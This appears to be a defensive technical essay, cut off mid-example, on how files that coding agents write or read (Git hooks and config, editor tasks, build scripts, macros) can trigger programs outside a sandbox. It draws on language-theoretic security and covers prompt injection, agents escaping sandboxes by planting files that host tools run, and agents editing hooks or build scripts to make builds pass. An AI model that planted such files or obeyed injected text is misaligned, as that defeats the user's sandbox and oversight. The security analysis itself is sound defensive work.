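# Hidden interpreters in files that AI agents treat as data

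## Files, interpreters and agent sandboxes: the basics

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools to read files, write files and run programs. People usually give it one folder to work in, called the workspace, and have the operating system block changes anywhere else. This arrangement treats writing a file as much less serious than running a program, which is a mistake for many ordinary files because they can cause programs to run. Git, which most developers use to record versions of their work, starts other programs when the configuration inside a folder names them. Code editors run tasks listed in a project file, office suites run macros, and build tools run scripts. An agent that reads or writes such files can trigger those programs without running anything itself.

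Mixing data with commands was a flaw in systems long before AI. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a person could work the switch by whistling into the handset. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. A project folder still mixes data with commands, because it contains both text that people only read and text that programs execute, often in the same format and sometimes in the same file.

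### When a file is data

A project folder might contain a settings file with three lines: the project's name, the maximum length of a line of code, and the name of a program that formats the code.

A text viewer displays the bytes as letters on a screen, and the third line has no more effect than the first. A parser, which is a program that breaks text into its parts, splits each line into a label and a value and stores the three pairs in memory, with no effect outside the parser. An editor that tidies code whenever the user saves a file runs the program named in the third value, so whoever wrote that line has chosen a program to run on the machine.

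Whether a file is data depends on the program that reads it, so nobody can tell by looking at the file alone, even if they know its format. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a survey of configuration files for coding agents, warns that it can recognise a file's format without establishing how each agent product will behave when given that file.

An interpreter, in the broad sense, is any program whose input determines which actions it takes. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (Source Academy edition) supports this broad definition: "we can regard almost any program as the evaluator for some language", where "evaluator" is its other word for interpreter. By this definition the text viewer is also an interpreter, though a harmless one, since the bytes determine which letters appear. The cases differ in the range of actions the input can trigger. In the viewer, it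 can only put marks on a screen, while in the editor it may be able to run any program on the machine. A spreadsheet's formula engine is somewhere in between.

A *hidden* interpreter acts on a file that the person or agent handling it believes is inert data. The term refers only to that belief, so it applies even though the editor's manual may well explain the feature on its first page.

A few kinds of file instruction come up again and again:

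- A hook is a command that a program runs by itself at a fixed moment in its work, for example when a session starts.
- A filter is a program through which another program passes a file's contents on their way into or out of storage.
- A macro is a small program inside a document, which the office suite runs.
- A build script lists the steps that turn source code into a finished program, and a build tool carries them out.

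Developers deliberately put build files and similar files in project folders because they save work. These files also require more trust than people notice. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, counts build files among the parts of a system that its owner has to trust, because an agent that can edit a build file can get a permitted build to print the contents of a file that the agent isn't allowed to read.

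*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) sorts the files around a coding agent by what they do: some execute, some instruct the model in plain language, some connect it to outside services, and some extend the editor with other people's code. Many harmful examples are valid text or JSON (a common format for settings) and contain no exploit code, so scanners that look for known malware often miss them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, who work on threat intelligence at Google, propose having an AI model judge what each file is meant to do. That will catch some bad files, but the builder of a sandbox faces a different problem, because a settings file that starts a harmless program and one that starts a malicious program can be identical except for the program's name.

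### The agent, its harness and the sandbox

The model in a coding agent only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions by carrying out the model's tool calls. It also returns the results and applies the permission rules. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. Running the tests starts a test program that reads files in the folder, and the model may never have looked at those files.

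Permission rules and sandboxes both limit what an agent can do on a machine. Permission rules apply before anything runs. The harness compares the requested tool call with a list of patterns, then allows it, refuses it, or asks the user to approve it. A sandbox limits what a process can read, write, run or contact while it runs, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex, the company's coding agent, between what the agent can technically do and when it must stop and ask.

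Asking users to approve an agent's actions has not worked very well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure proves little by itself, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The company then added a sandbox in which the agent could mostly work without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Much of the protection that once depended on the user's attention now depends on what the sandbox allows.

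Agent sandboxes usually limit writing to the workspace. By default, Claude Code and Codex let sandboxed commands write only there and to a place for temporary files, with no network access until the user or the configuration grants some. Unless someone adds restrictions, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Programs that the agent starts inherit the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. If a test script in a stranger's project tries to alter the user's files outside the workspace, the operating system blocks it.

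Products differ in which processes their sandboxes enclose, so anyone judging a sandbox should check this. Codex applies its sandbox in its default mode. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on, and it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Permission rules govern the harness's own file-editing tools, while hooks and local tool servers (helper programs that give the model extra tools) run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists ways to enclose the entire harness, up to a separate virtual machine.

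These controls also can't limit which programs read a file or how they use it. Roy ran a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. The compiler had to read certain files containing unpublished or licensed models, which the agent was not supposed to see. The container could distinguish user accounts and folders, the permission rules could match the text of a command and a path, and the sandbox could match a path, but none of them could identify the program reading the file. Roy's concern was secrecy, and the result holds for an ordinary user who cannot change the harness or the system's kernel. The same gap affects hidden interpreters, because a path rule can let the agent write a file but can't require that no program ever treat that file as instructions.

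### The reading side and the writing side

Trouble can come from either direction. On the reading side, the agent opens a folder that somebody else prepared, and a helper program carries out instructions in it. Anthropic received three reports of this sort between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, when a developer copied a stranger's project to review a proposed change, Claude Code read the project's settings file at startup, before showing the trust prompt that asks whether the folder's contents may configure or run programs. A hook in that file therefore ran before the developer had agreed to anything. The fix for all three was to ignore a project's configuration until the user had accepted the folder. The hidden interpreter in these cases was the harness itself. Editors can behave in the same way, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra mention that routine acts such as starting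 a debugger or rebuilding a container may run a stranger's code.

An agent inside a sandbox is allowed to write files in the workspace. The handoff happens later, when a host tool, meaning a program outside the sandbox such as the user's editor or Git, reads one of these files and acts on it with the user's full rights. Commey (2026) points out in *Names Are Not Objects* that an agent's writes outlive its session, so the handoff may come hours after the agent has stopped. Commey also cites a series of seven disclosed escapes from agent sandboxes. In most of them, the agent planted a file that a tool outside the sandbox then ran, without breaking the sandbox itself.

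The sandbox did not help because it limits only a process and that process's children. The user's editor is neither, so the limits do not apply when it opens the file.

According to its documentation, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the harness's own files. The sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's configuration files, even inside the workspace, because Anthropic warns that a command that can edit them could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. These read-only exceptions, or protected paths, cover only files read by programs that the vendor anticipated. A user can also weaken the sandbox by letting a particular tool run outside it. If that tool takes instructions from a file in the workspace, the agent can control the tool by editing the file.

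The two sides differ in how much damage a single mistake can do. When a command from the agent starts the helper program, the helper normally runs inside the sandbox, and a hostile folder can make it do little that the agent couldn't already do. When the harness or the editor starts the helper, it has all the user's access. On the writing side, the second case is normal, because a host tool runs outside the sandbox by definition. The danger therefore depends more on the rights of the program that will read a file than on the file's location.

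### How an outsider gets to choose the file

A host tool that follows instructions in the agent's files is a concern mainly because the agent may write something its user didn't want. Prompt injection can cause this. It is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate.

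David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for ordinary entries. The cure for SQL injection is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. A language model receives instructions and documents through the same channel, as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes), and predicts the next token from all of them. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its rights.

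Training makes such attacks less likely to succeed. On one benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7, rising to around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. These rates are low for a model but too high for a security boundary, because an attacker can leave text in many places and wait for an agent to read it.

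An outsider with no account on the machine cannot write to the workspace, but can write a web page, a bug report or the README of a public project. If the agent reads that text and follows it, the outsider has chosen the contents of a file in the workspace, and a host tool may later act on them. For the threat model, Commey assumes that the attacker controls everything inside the sandbox, as though an injection had succeeded completely. This is pessimistic about the model's behavior, but it is the right assumption for testing a sandbox because the result then does not depend on how well the model behaves in a particular run.

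An agent can also write a dangerous file without an attacker. Anthropic lists user misuse and model misbehaviour as risks alongside outside attack, and reports that its own models have left a sandbox to finish a task. An agent working on a broken build may change a hook or a build script because that makes the build pass.

### The question to test

The central question is which files, read by which programs and under whose rights, can cause an action nobody approved. This can be checked on an actual machine. The rule "The agent may write only in its workspace" doesn't answer the question, because it specifies where the agent may write but not which programs read those files or whose rights they run with.

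The first step is to list the interpreters (Git, the editor, the build and installation tools, the office suite and the harness), because without that list no one knows which files matter. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats every input as a sentence in a formal language, helps identify which of those files a checker could reliably recognise as harmless. The second step is to open unfamiliar folders without letting them start anything. Third, the check that approves a request and the tool that carries it out have to interpret the request in the same way, or the tool may do something the check did not approve. The fourth step is to limit which files the agent can leave for host tools and what those tools may do with them. The last step is measurement, which has to include what happens when the user reopens the folder after the agent has finished.

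## What formal language theory says about separating data from code

Anyone who has to judge the files an agent leaves behind would like a program that reads a file and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Such a program is easy to write for some kinds of file and provably impossible for others. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research, uses formal language theory to tell these cases apart. Its founders, including Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus, were mostly thinking about network protocols, but little of their argument depends on a network.

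In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) describe attacks on software as crafted inputs that make a program carry out computations its designers did not expect. If that is the problem, the set of inputs a program accepts needs as much design as the program itself.

### Inputs as a language

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. For a file, the alphabet is usually the 256 possible byte values. The language L of valid inputs contains every file that the program's author means it to accept, and no others. A recogniser for L only decides whether a string belongs to L. The rest of the program processes only the strings that the recogniser accepts.

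Every program that takes input has a recogniser, since it rejects some inputs and processes the rest. Often nobody designed this recogniser, and it accepts more than the program's author intended. The organisers of LangSec's 2026 workshop describe all software that processes inputs as an interpreter and the inputs as its programs, so that "input validation is not essentially different from program verification". In this broad sense of "interpreter", checking an input is as hard as checking a program written in the input language, which is easy if the language is weak enough.

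In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into classes of increasing complexity, and computer scientists later matched each class with the simplest kind of machine that can recognise it. Two questions matter for security. The membership question is whether a given string belongs to a language, and the equivalence question is whether two grammars describe exactly the same language. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer.

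| Class of language | Machine it needs | Typical content | Membership decidable? | Equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states and no other memory | A flat list of settings | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States plus a stack, with never more than one possible move | Nested data, such as JSON | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | States plus a stack, with a choice of moves | Nested data that may have two readings | Yes | Not in general |
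| Context-sensitive | A Turing machine with memory limited by the input's length | Parts whose validity depends on distant parts | Yes, but often impractical | Not in general |
| Recursively enumerable | An unrestricted Turing machine | The set of all programs that eventually stop | Not in general | Not in general |

Membership remains decidable up to the context-sensitive languages, but O'Connor notes in *CBCL* (2026), a paper on a message language for software agents, that the problem is PSPACE-complete there. Checks can therefore become impractically slow as inputs grow. Equivalence becomes undecidable sooner, once a context-free grammar may be ambiguous. LangSec therefore recommends using nothing more complex than deterministic context-free languages. In Rik Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus calls pushdown automata (the machines with a stack) a "sweet spot of predictability".

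Theorists use "recogniser" a little differently. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a paper from the 2026 workshop, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith explain that a theorist's recogniser may run forever on a string outside the language, while a "decider" always gives an answer. A security check has to be a decider, but no decider exists for an undecidable language. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the designer must either accept a check that is sometimes wrong or change the language.

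### Two principles of design

The table leads to two rules. First, an input language should be the least powerful one that does the job. Sassaman and colleagues present this as an extension of least privilege, the rule that a program should have no more rights than it needs. They treat computational power as another privilege that an attacker can use. If a format doesn't need nesting, its grammar should not allow it. Any addition that makes the language more powerful should go through a risk assessment, just as a request for administrator rights would.

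SQL, the language of database queries, was context-free until its designers added recursive queries. That made it Turing-complete, meaning that a query can express any computation. Web developers had been trying to keep hostile SQL out with regular expressions, which describe only regular languages and so could not have validated SQL even before that change. Robert Hansen and Patterson proposed that developers instead write a grammar for the few forms of query their application needs, generate a parser from it, and reject everything else.

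The second principle is that programs that pass data to each other need equivalent parsers. Otherwise, one program may approve a message that means something else to the other, a flaw known as a parser differential. Dan Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson looked for these flaws in the libraries that read website certificates. They found that the issuing authority and a browser could read different site names from the same certificate, so the owner of an obscure site could have impersonated a bank. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, reports that the study found over 20 differentials. It also describes the Android "Master Key" flaws, in which the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app read the package's contents differently. The eventual remedy included using the same parser for both jobs.

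In practice, people usually get equivalence by sharing a parser. A general procedure exists for comparing two deterministic context-free grammars, but Momot and colleagues admit that it is hardly practical for working developers and recommend generating parsers from one written grammar. The same problem occurs in coding agents when a permission check and a shell parse the same command differently.

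The two principles also conflict with Postel's law, the advice to be liberal in what you accept, which shaped the internet. Each programmer who follows it tolerates different deviations from the format, so their parsers come to interpret the same input differently.

### Recognising the whole input first

A recogniser helps only if it finishes before anything else starts. Momot and colleagues use the term "shotgun parsing" for code in which validity checks are scattered among the instructions that process the input. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of the input, and its state is hard to predict. The program should instead check the entire input against the grammar first and reject it if anything is wrong. It should also not repair a bad input, because an attacker can use the repair to assemble something that the check never saw.

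Momot and colleagues estimated that better input handling would have averted 35 of the 47 vulnerabilities catalogued from January 2015 to June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. These classifications call for some caution because the same researchers proposed the method being assessed. The survey is decent evidence for recognising input before processing it, but it offers little evidence about where to set the limit on grammars, because they traced none of the 47 to an input language stronger than deterministic context-free.

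Momot and colleagues quote an objection from 1973 that checking the form of every input could take more work than the useful processing. At LangSec's 2026 workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith presented a way to reduce this work by identifying which functions receive a value unchanged and so don't need to check it again. The extra work hardly matters for a settings file of a few hundred lines, which an editor reads once when it opens a folder.

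### A settings file, worked through

The settings file from the beginning had a project name, a maximum line length and the name of a program that formats code. Written as keys and values, it might be:

```
name=harbour
width=88
formatter=neatcode
```

The format is regular. A machine with three states can check it, apart from a fourth state for rejection. It begins in state A, at the start of a line. A lower-case letter takes it to state B, where it stays for as long as letters follow. An equals sign takes it from B to state C, where it accepts any character except a line break. A line break takes it from C back to A. Any other move leads to rejection, and the file is valid if the machine is in A when the file ends. A regular expression expresses the same rule in one line:

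```
([a-z]+=[^\n]*\n)*
```

The check can be stricter and still be regular. It can require exactly these three keys and allow only digits after `width`, with a maximum of three digits. An algorithm can always determine whether two such checkers, written by different people, accept the same files.

Now suppose that the editor hands the value of `formatter` to a shell, which runs it. The file is still regular and the checker still accepts it, but this shows only that the line has some characters after the equals sign. The sandbox's builder wants to know whether running those characters would do any harm, which is a question about the behaviour of a program.

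Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a checker could always recognise harmful programs, where "harmful" means that a program deletes the user's files. For any program P, we could build a program Q that simulates P in isolation, so that P can't touch anything, and deletes the files only if the simulation ends. Q is harmful exactly when P eventually stops, so checking Q would determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist. Momot and colleagues draw the same conclusion for formats that contain scripts: "Malicious code is impossible to detect with certainty."

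This result rules out only a checker that is right about all programs. Many individual programs are easy to judge. A checker can also work well by rejecting everything it can't prove harmless, which makes it a recogniser for a small language of simple programs. Momot and colleagues note that the question is decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite, but that the work involved is very often impractical.

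A more practical difficulty is that the value `neatcode` only names a program, which is stored in another file. Even a perfect program checker would have to examine the right file, and that file may change after the check. The damage the program can do also depends on whose permissions it runs with.

The third version of the file takes the program out. The user chooses a formatter in the editor's own settings, outside the workspace, and the project file may only switch it on or off:

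```
name=harbour
width=88
format_on_save=true
```

The last value must be `true` or `false`, so a recogniser only has to compare it with those two words. The file can no longer name an arbitrary program, so nobody needs to predict what one would do. A person can check in advance whether both possible outcomes are acceptable.

A yes-or-no setting could still switch off a safety feature, so somebody has to consider what each value does. The chosen formatter also must not take the name of another program from another file in the workspace, because the field that names a program would then only have moved to that file. But these are finite questions about known software, and an engineer can settle them by reading manuals and testing.

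The search engine Elasticsearch let queries contain scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language. After a first flaw, its developers kept the scripts but tried to filter out dangerous ones, and attackers got past the filter too. Momot and colleagues think a minimal query language would almost certainly have avoided the problem. Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues report in *Mismorphism* that the developers then had to look into replacing Groovy with something safer and less dynamic.

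To be enforceable, a rule for an agent sandbox must therefore remove program-valued fields from the files an agent may write, or make the host tool ignore them. A rule that allows such fields and inspects the programs in them may catch many harmful programs, but it can't guarantee that it catches them all. Removing or ignoring the fields is less convenient. For example, a project can't specify its own formatter, so each developer has to set one up.

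### Weird machines and documented features

LangSec may not apply to hooks and macros. Its founders wanted to prevent *unintended* computation, and a hook is a feature that developers designed, tested and documented.

The LangSec term for unintended computation is "weird machine". When crafted input puts a program in a state its author never planned for, the program may keep applying its normal operations to abnormal data instead of crashing. An attacker who knows how it behaves can then steer it with further input. Sassaman and colleagues regard the exploit as a program and the collection of bugs and borrowed features as the machine it runs on.

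Thomas Dullien thought that LangSec researchers used the term "weird machine" loosely, and set out to define it in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He begins with the machine that the programmer meant to build, which has a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Real software imitates this intended machine on a general-purpose computer. Some of the computer's states correspond to intended states, and some are brief stages on the way from one intended state to the next. All the others are weird states. A weird machine results when the program's ordinary operations act on weird states, with the attacker's input as its instructions. An exploit is a sequence of such instructions that breaks a security property of the intended machine.

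Dullien tests the definitions on a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the matching secret, and the server then deletes the pair. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. With 32-bit passwords, this means the chance of obtaining a secret is at most the number of requests the attacker sends divided by 2^32. Dullien then assumes an extremely powerful attacker, who can stop the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its main memory.

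Dullien wrote the server in two ways. One version stores the pairs in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of the next. A single flipped bit can send the server to the wrong address, where it treats other data as a password, and the attacker can then extract the secret with a few ordinary-looking requests. The other version stores the pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to finish. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version gives the attacker no significant advantage, because an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra requests.

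Both versions accept exactly the same input, pairs of numbers, which is a very simple input language. Only one is exploitable, because they arrange their memory differently. A weak input language is therefore not enough to prevent exploitation when something else can corrupt the program's state. Sassaman and colleagues concede that a provably correct parser greatly reduces what an attacker can reach but "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

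By Dullien's definitions, an editor that runs a hook contains no weird machine. It reads the setting, starts the named program and returns to waiting for the user. All these states are intended, so the vendor has no bug to find. The problem came from someone believing that the file was only data.

The definitions do fit when applied to the agent, sandbox and host tool together. The sandbox's builder intends a machine in which nothing the agent writes can start a program with the user's full rights. When the editor runs a hook from the agent's file, the combined system enters a state that the intended machine doesn't have, even though each component behaves as documented. A hidden interpreter is a clear example of the kind of mismatch to which Anantharaman and colleagues trace vulnerabilities in general, where designers, programmers and users hold different beliefs about the same system.

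LangSec research also covers deliberate features. Momot and colleagues discuss contracts in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose designers chose to make the contract language Turing-complete, so an attacker could carry out a massive theft using steps the language allowed. They also discuss TrueType fonts, which most people would call data but which contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. Combined with a separate memory flaw, such a program could alter the operating system kernel's memory.

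The first principle therefore carries over well, because the ability to start a program is a privilege whether or not a manual mentions it. Recognition before action also carries over. When Claude Code read a project's settings and ran a hook before showing the trust prompt, it acted on input the user had not yet accepted, and the fix made it wait for the user's decision.

A correct parser for the vendor's own format is much less useful, because a line that names a hook is valid in that format and the parser will pass it to the code that runs the hook. The recogniser has to check input against a smaller language chosen for safety, and choosing that language requires knowing which fields can cause programs to run. Formal language theory can't supply a list of those fields, which has to be compiled for each tool from manuals, source code and experiments.

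The class of the outer format can also mislead. A JSON file can hold a command as easily as a name. Sassaman and colleagues praise JSON as close to their ideal for exchanging structured data, but this is true only of its syntax. Momot and colleagues accordingly treat the power of what the fields mean separately from the difficulty of parsing them, and O'Connor ranks protocols by everything that happens to a message from arrival to final effect. A builder who applies the table to an agent's files should also consider what happens after parsing, and put a simple settings file that names a shell command in the bottom row.

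### Formats that already exist

The practical objection to LangSec is that most formats are decades old and millions of people depend on them. Nobody can remove macros from the world's spreadsheets, for example. LangSec's supporters acknowledge this on their page of slogans, where they write that excess computing power, once created, "cannot be destroyed, because of backward compatibility", and that it can be fought only in the design of new protocols.

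Real formats also don't fit the classic hierarchy neatly. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a length field, which gives the number of characters that follow it. Length fields are very common in binary files, but the familiar grammar classes describe them badly. Most practical formats also have a maximum size, which technically makes them finite and therefore regular, but the corresponding lookup table would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. The table of classes is a good guide to where trouble starts, even though it describes formats such as PDF poorly.

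Developers use Python's pickle format to save objects, including machine-learning models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine. Many users can't give up such a powerful format, so they rely on scanners that try to detect malicious files. At the 2026 workshop, Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas reported on a tool that feeds generated files to Python's three built-in implementations of pickle and compares the results. It found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could let a file evade security scanners. A scanner can't reliably determine in general whether a program is malicious, and it may also interpret the file differently from the software that loads it.

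The LangSec approach is to keep the old format unchanged and filter it down to a safe subset at the point of entry. According to Wikipedia's article on LangSec, PDF was the first test case. Felix Lindner had earlier built such a filter for Flash, a web animation format with two kinds of embedded program code and a long record of security flaws.

This reply is more convincing for developers' settings files than for PDFs. The syntax of settings files is already simple, so the filter is a short program and the parsing is rarely in doubt. The filter removes a feature that somebody is using, such as a team's shared build task, but an organisation can decide who may define such tasks and where without inventing a new format. Office documents are harder because the computation in them is often the reason they exist. Will Crichton and Shriram Krishnamurthi, who gave a keynote at LangSec's 2024 workshop,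 observed that computation tends to be an afterthought in the design of document formats, and asked whether a document language designed from scratch could be secure by construction.

New formats can be designed with stricter limits from the start. O'Connor's CBCL lets software agents add new kinds of message while they are running, yet the whole language stays deterministic context-free. A definition may not refer to itself, directly or through others, must stay within fixed limits on size, depth and time, and can't redefine the eight basic message types. O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to prove that these rules keep the language deterministic context-free, so a receiving program can always determine whether a message is valid. The guarantee covers the parser and the expansion of definitions, but not what an agent does with a message afterwards, and one of the basic messages carries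 a line of ordinary English.

### A reader without a grammar

That line of English is a problem when a language model reads it. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, which can be read as an argument about grammar. SQL's grammar distinguishes commands from values, so a developer can keep them apart. A model's sequence of tokens has no such grammar, and "instruction" and "data" are only words that people apply to parts of it.

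Researchers have tried training models to prioritize the user's instructions, marking the untrusted parts of a prompt, and detecting attacks before the model reads them. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. Some make attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases work least well, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Web developers had much the same problem when they filtered SQL with regular expressions.

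O'Connor places language-model agents in the bottom class of the hierarchy and argues that deciding whether an arbitrary message will cause harmful behaviour means solving undecidable problems. This is right for an agent whose tools can run any code, but less clear for the model alone. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its text always finishes, so you can find out what it does with a particular text by running it. However, nobody has defined L, the set of texts that are harmless to a model, so a recogniser has nothing to compare a text with. The organisers of the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security* note that the field still has no shared formal definition of security for language models, and they treat it as an open question whether the weakness is inherent in current architectures.

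Operating systems solved much of a similar problem with memory by marking each region as either writable or executable, so that a program can't run what an attacker has just written. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds no widely adopted counterpart for language models and recommends enforcing the separation with software outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even perfect separation inside the model would not be enough, because hostile data can do damage as the argument of a tool call. For example, an agent asked to set up a project may correctly treat the README as data but still copy a value from it into a settings file, where the editor will run it.

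Some recent defences track where text came from instead of judging its content. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a harness that labels data by source and restricts what labelled data may influence, with computer-checked security proofs. On a benchmark of banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs under attack. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, a leading earlier defence, did with CaMeL's policy checks switched off.

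It is still hard to say what such a system should guarantee. A useful agent has to let a web page affect what it does, so *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) rejects the strictest rule, that untrusted content must have no influence on the agent's actions. Dongol instead compares the agent with a hypothetical version whose model never obeys untrusted content, and calls the agent secure if it leaks nothing that the hypothetical version wouldn't.

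David C relays a simpler rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A coding agent that had read a stranger's README could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do, which on most machines is nothing. Few developers would accept that restriction.

A builder can't filter program-valued fields out of the README either, because any sentence in it might act as one. But the settings file that the agent writes afterwards has a grammar, and the program that will read it is known, so a recogniser can reject forbidden fields no matter what the model has read.

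## Finding the commands in a Git repository

Git is a sensible first entry in the list of interpreters because most folders that people give to coding agents are Git repositories, and the agent, its harness and the user's editor may all run Git in them. A repository consists of the working files, which people edit, and metadata, usually in a subfolder called `.git`, which holds the project's history and the settings and scripts for that copy. A file is *tracked* if Git records its versions. A developer *stages* a changed file to include it in the next recorded version, called a *commit*, and *checks out* a version to bring its files back into the working folder.

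### Where Git finds programs to run

The oldest mechanism is the hook, traditionally a script in the metadata's `hooks` folder. One such script can run just before Git records a commit. According to Git's manual page on hooks, Git ignores scripts that lack the executable bit, the file-system mark that lets a file run as a program. A new repository normally contains only sample hooks, which do nothing until somebody renames them.

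Since April 2026, a hook can also be a few lines in a configuration file. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) explains that developers can write a hook's command and the event that triggers it into their personal settings, and attach several hooks to one event. The same lines work in a repository's own configuration. Anyone looking for hooks now has to read the configuration as well as the `hooks` folder, and hooks defined there have no executable bit to identify them.

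Configuration could start programs long before that. For example, it can name the editor for commit messages, the program that compares two versions of a file, and the one that connects to a server. In 2017, the Git developer Jeff King wrote on Git's mailing list that there were "really a ton of config options" that could run arbitrary commands. King also warned that anyone marking the unsafe ones individually would probably miss some, or later add a new one and mark it wrongly.

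Filters are more complicated. The configuration says what program a filter runs, but a different file says which files go through it.

Some of these programs start during commands that seem only to read files. `git status`, which lists changed files, can call a monitoring program named in the configuration. Many command prompts run `git status` in the background to show the current branch, and some coding agents run Git as soon as they start, so opening an unfamiliar folder may be enough to start such a program. A permission rule that lets an agent run "read-only" Git commands without asking may therefore let other programs run too.

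### What a clone copies

People usually obtain a repository by cloning it, typically from a server. Git copies the tracked files and their history into the clone and writes a new configuration for it. Git does not copy the original's configuration or hooks.

According to the security section of Git's documentation, some settings and hooks can run arbitrary shell commands, but cloning a stranger's repository and reading its history is generally safe because a clone doesn't copy those settings or hooks. Running Git inside a metadata folder from an untrusted source is not safe. Collabora, whose developer built the new configuration-based hooks, says that, for security reasons, nobody can commit a hook and have it run automatically on other people's machines.

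A tracked file can still contain any script. Git won't run the script just because it is in the repository, but an editor or an installation tool might, so a fresh clone is safe to use with Git but not necessarily with other tools.

The boundary has also had bugs. In 2014, GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* described a flaw on file systems that don't distinguish capital from small letters. During a clone, a crafted set of tracked files could overwrite Git's own configuration, which a clone doesn't normally copy. Git's developers fixed the most recent batch of six flaws on 10 November 2026 (Newren, 2026, *Git security vulnerabilities announced*). One of them let a malicious repository run code during a recursive clone, which also fetches the other repositories that a project includes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Git fixes six vulnerabilities, including code execution during recursive clones*).

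Updating Git fixes bugs like these, but it doesn't stop a hostile hook in a metadata folder that somebody copied whole, because running hooks is Git's documented behavior.

### Copies that bring the settings along

A repository can reach a machine without being cloned. Nieder (2017), *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, the message that started the mailing-list discussion, describes a person who zips a damaged repository and sends it to a Git expert for help. The archive includes the metadata, so the expert's first Git command may run whatever program the sender's configuration names. In another example, several people work in one repository on a shared network drive. Anyone who can change the repository's settings or hooks may be able to run commands as its most privileged user.

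Someone later asked on the same list about sharing a repository within a team as an archive when one member might be malicious. King (2020) answered that running Git commands in such a copy was "absolutely not safe". A day later, King added that the remedy is to clone the untrusted copy and work only in the clone. This restores the boundary because the new clone gets fresh settings and no hooks.

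The remedy depends on a current version of Git. GCVE's *CVE-2024-32465* (2024), a public record of a flaw, states that earlier fixes were not enough for repositories that arrive in archives, and lists the 2024 versions that fixed this. Git's manual now recommends an option that copies a local repository as though it were on another machine. For extra safety, it suggests running the program that reads the untrusted copy under a separate user account with few rights.

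An agent that can write to Git's metadata also removes the boundary. Even if the user made a clean clone, it is no safer than a stranger's archive if the agent can edit its configuration or add a hook. The agent's commands then run with the user's permissions the next time the user runs a Git command, or sooner if the editor automatically refreshes its list of changed files. This is the main reason to keep Git's metadata read-only in a sandbox.

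### Git LFS, step by step

Git keeps every version of every file, so large images and recordings soon make a repository slow to copy. Git Large File Storage (Git LFS), a widely used extension, uses a filter to store the large files separately and leave short pointers in the history.

Suppose a team is drawing a map of a harbour in Photoshop. Their project has a tracked file called `.gitattributes`, which contains this line:

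```
*.psd filter=lfs
```

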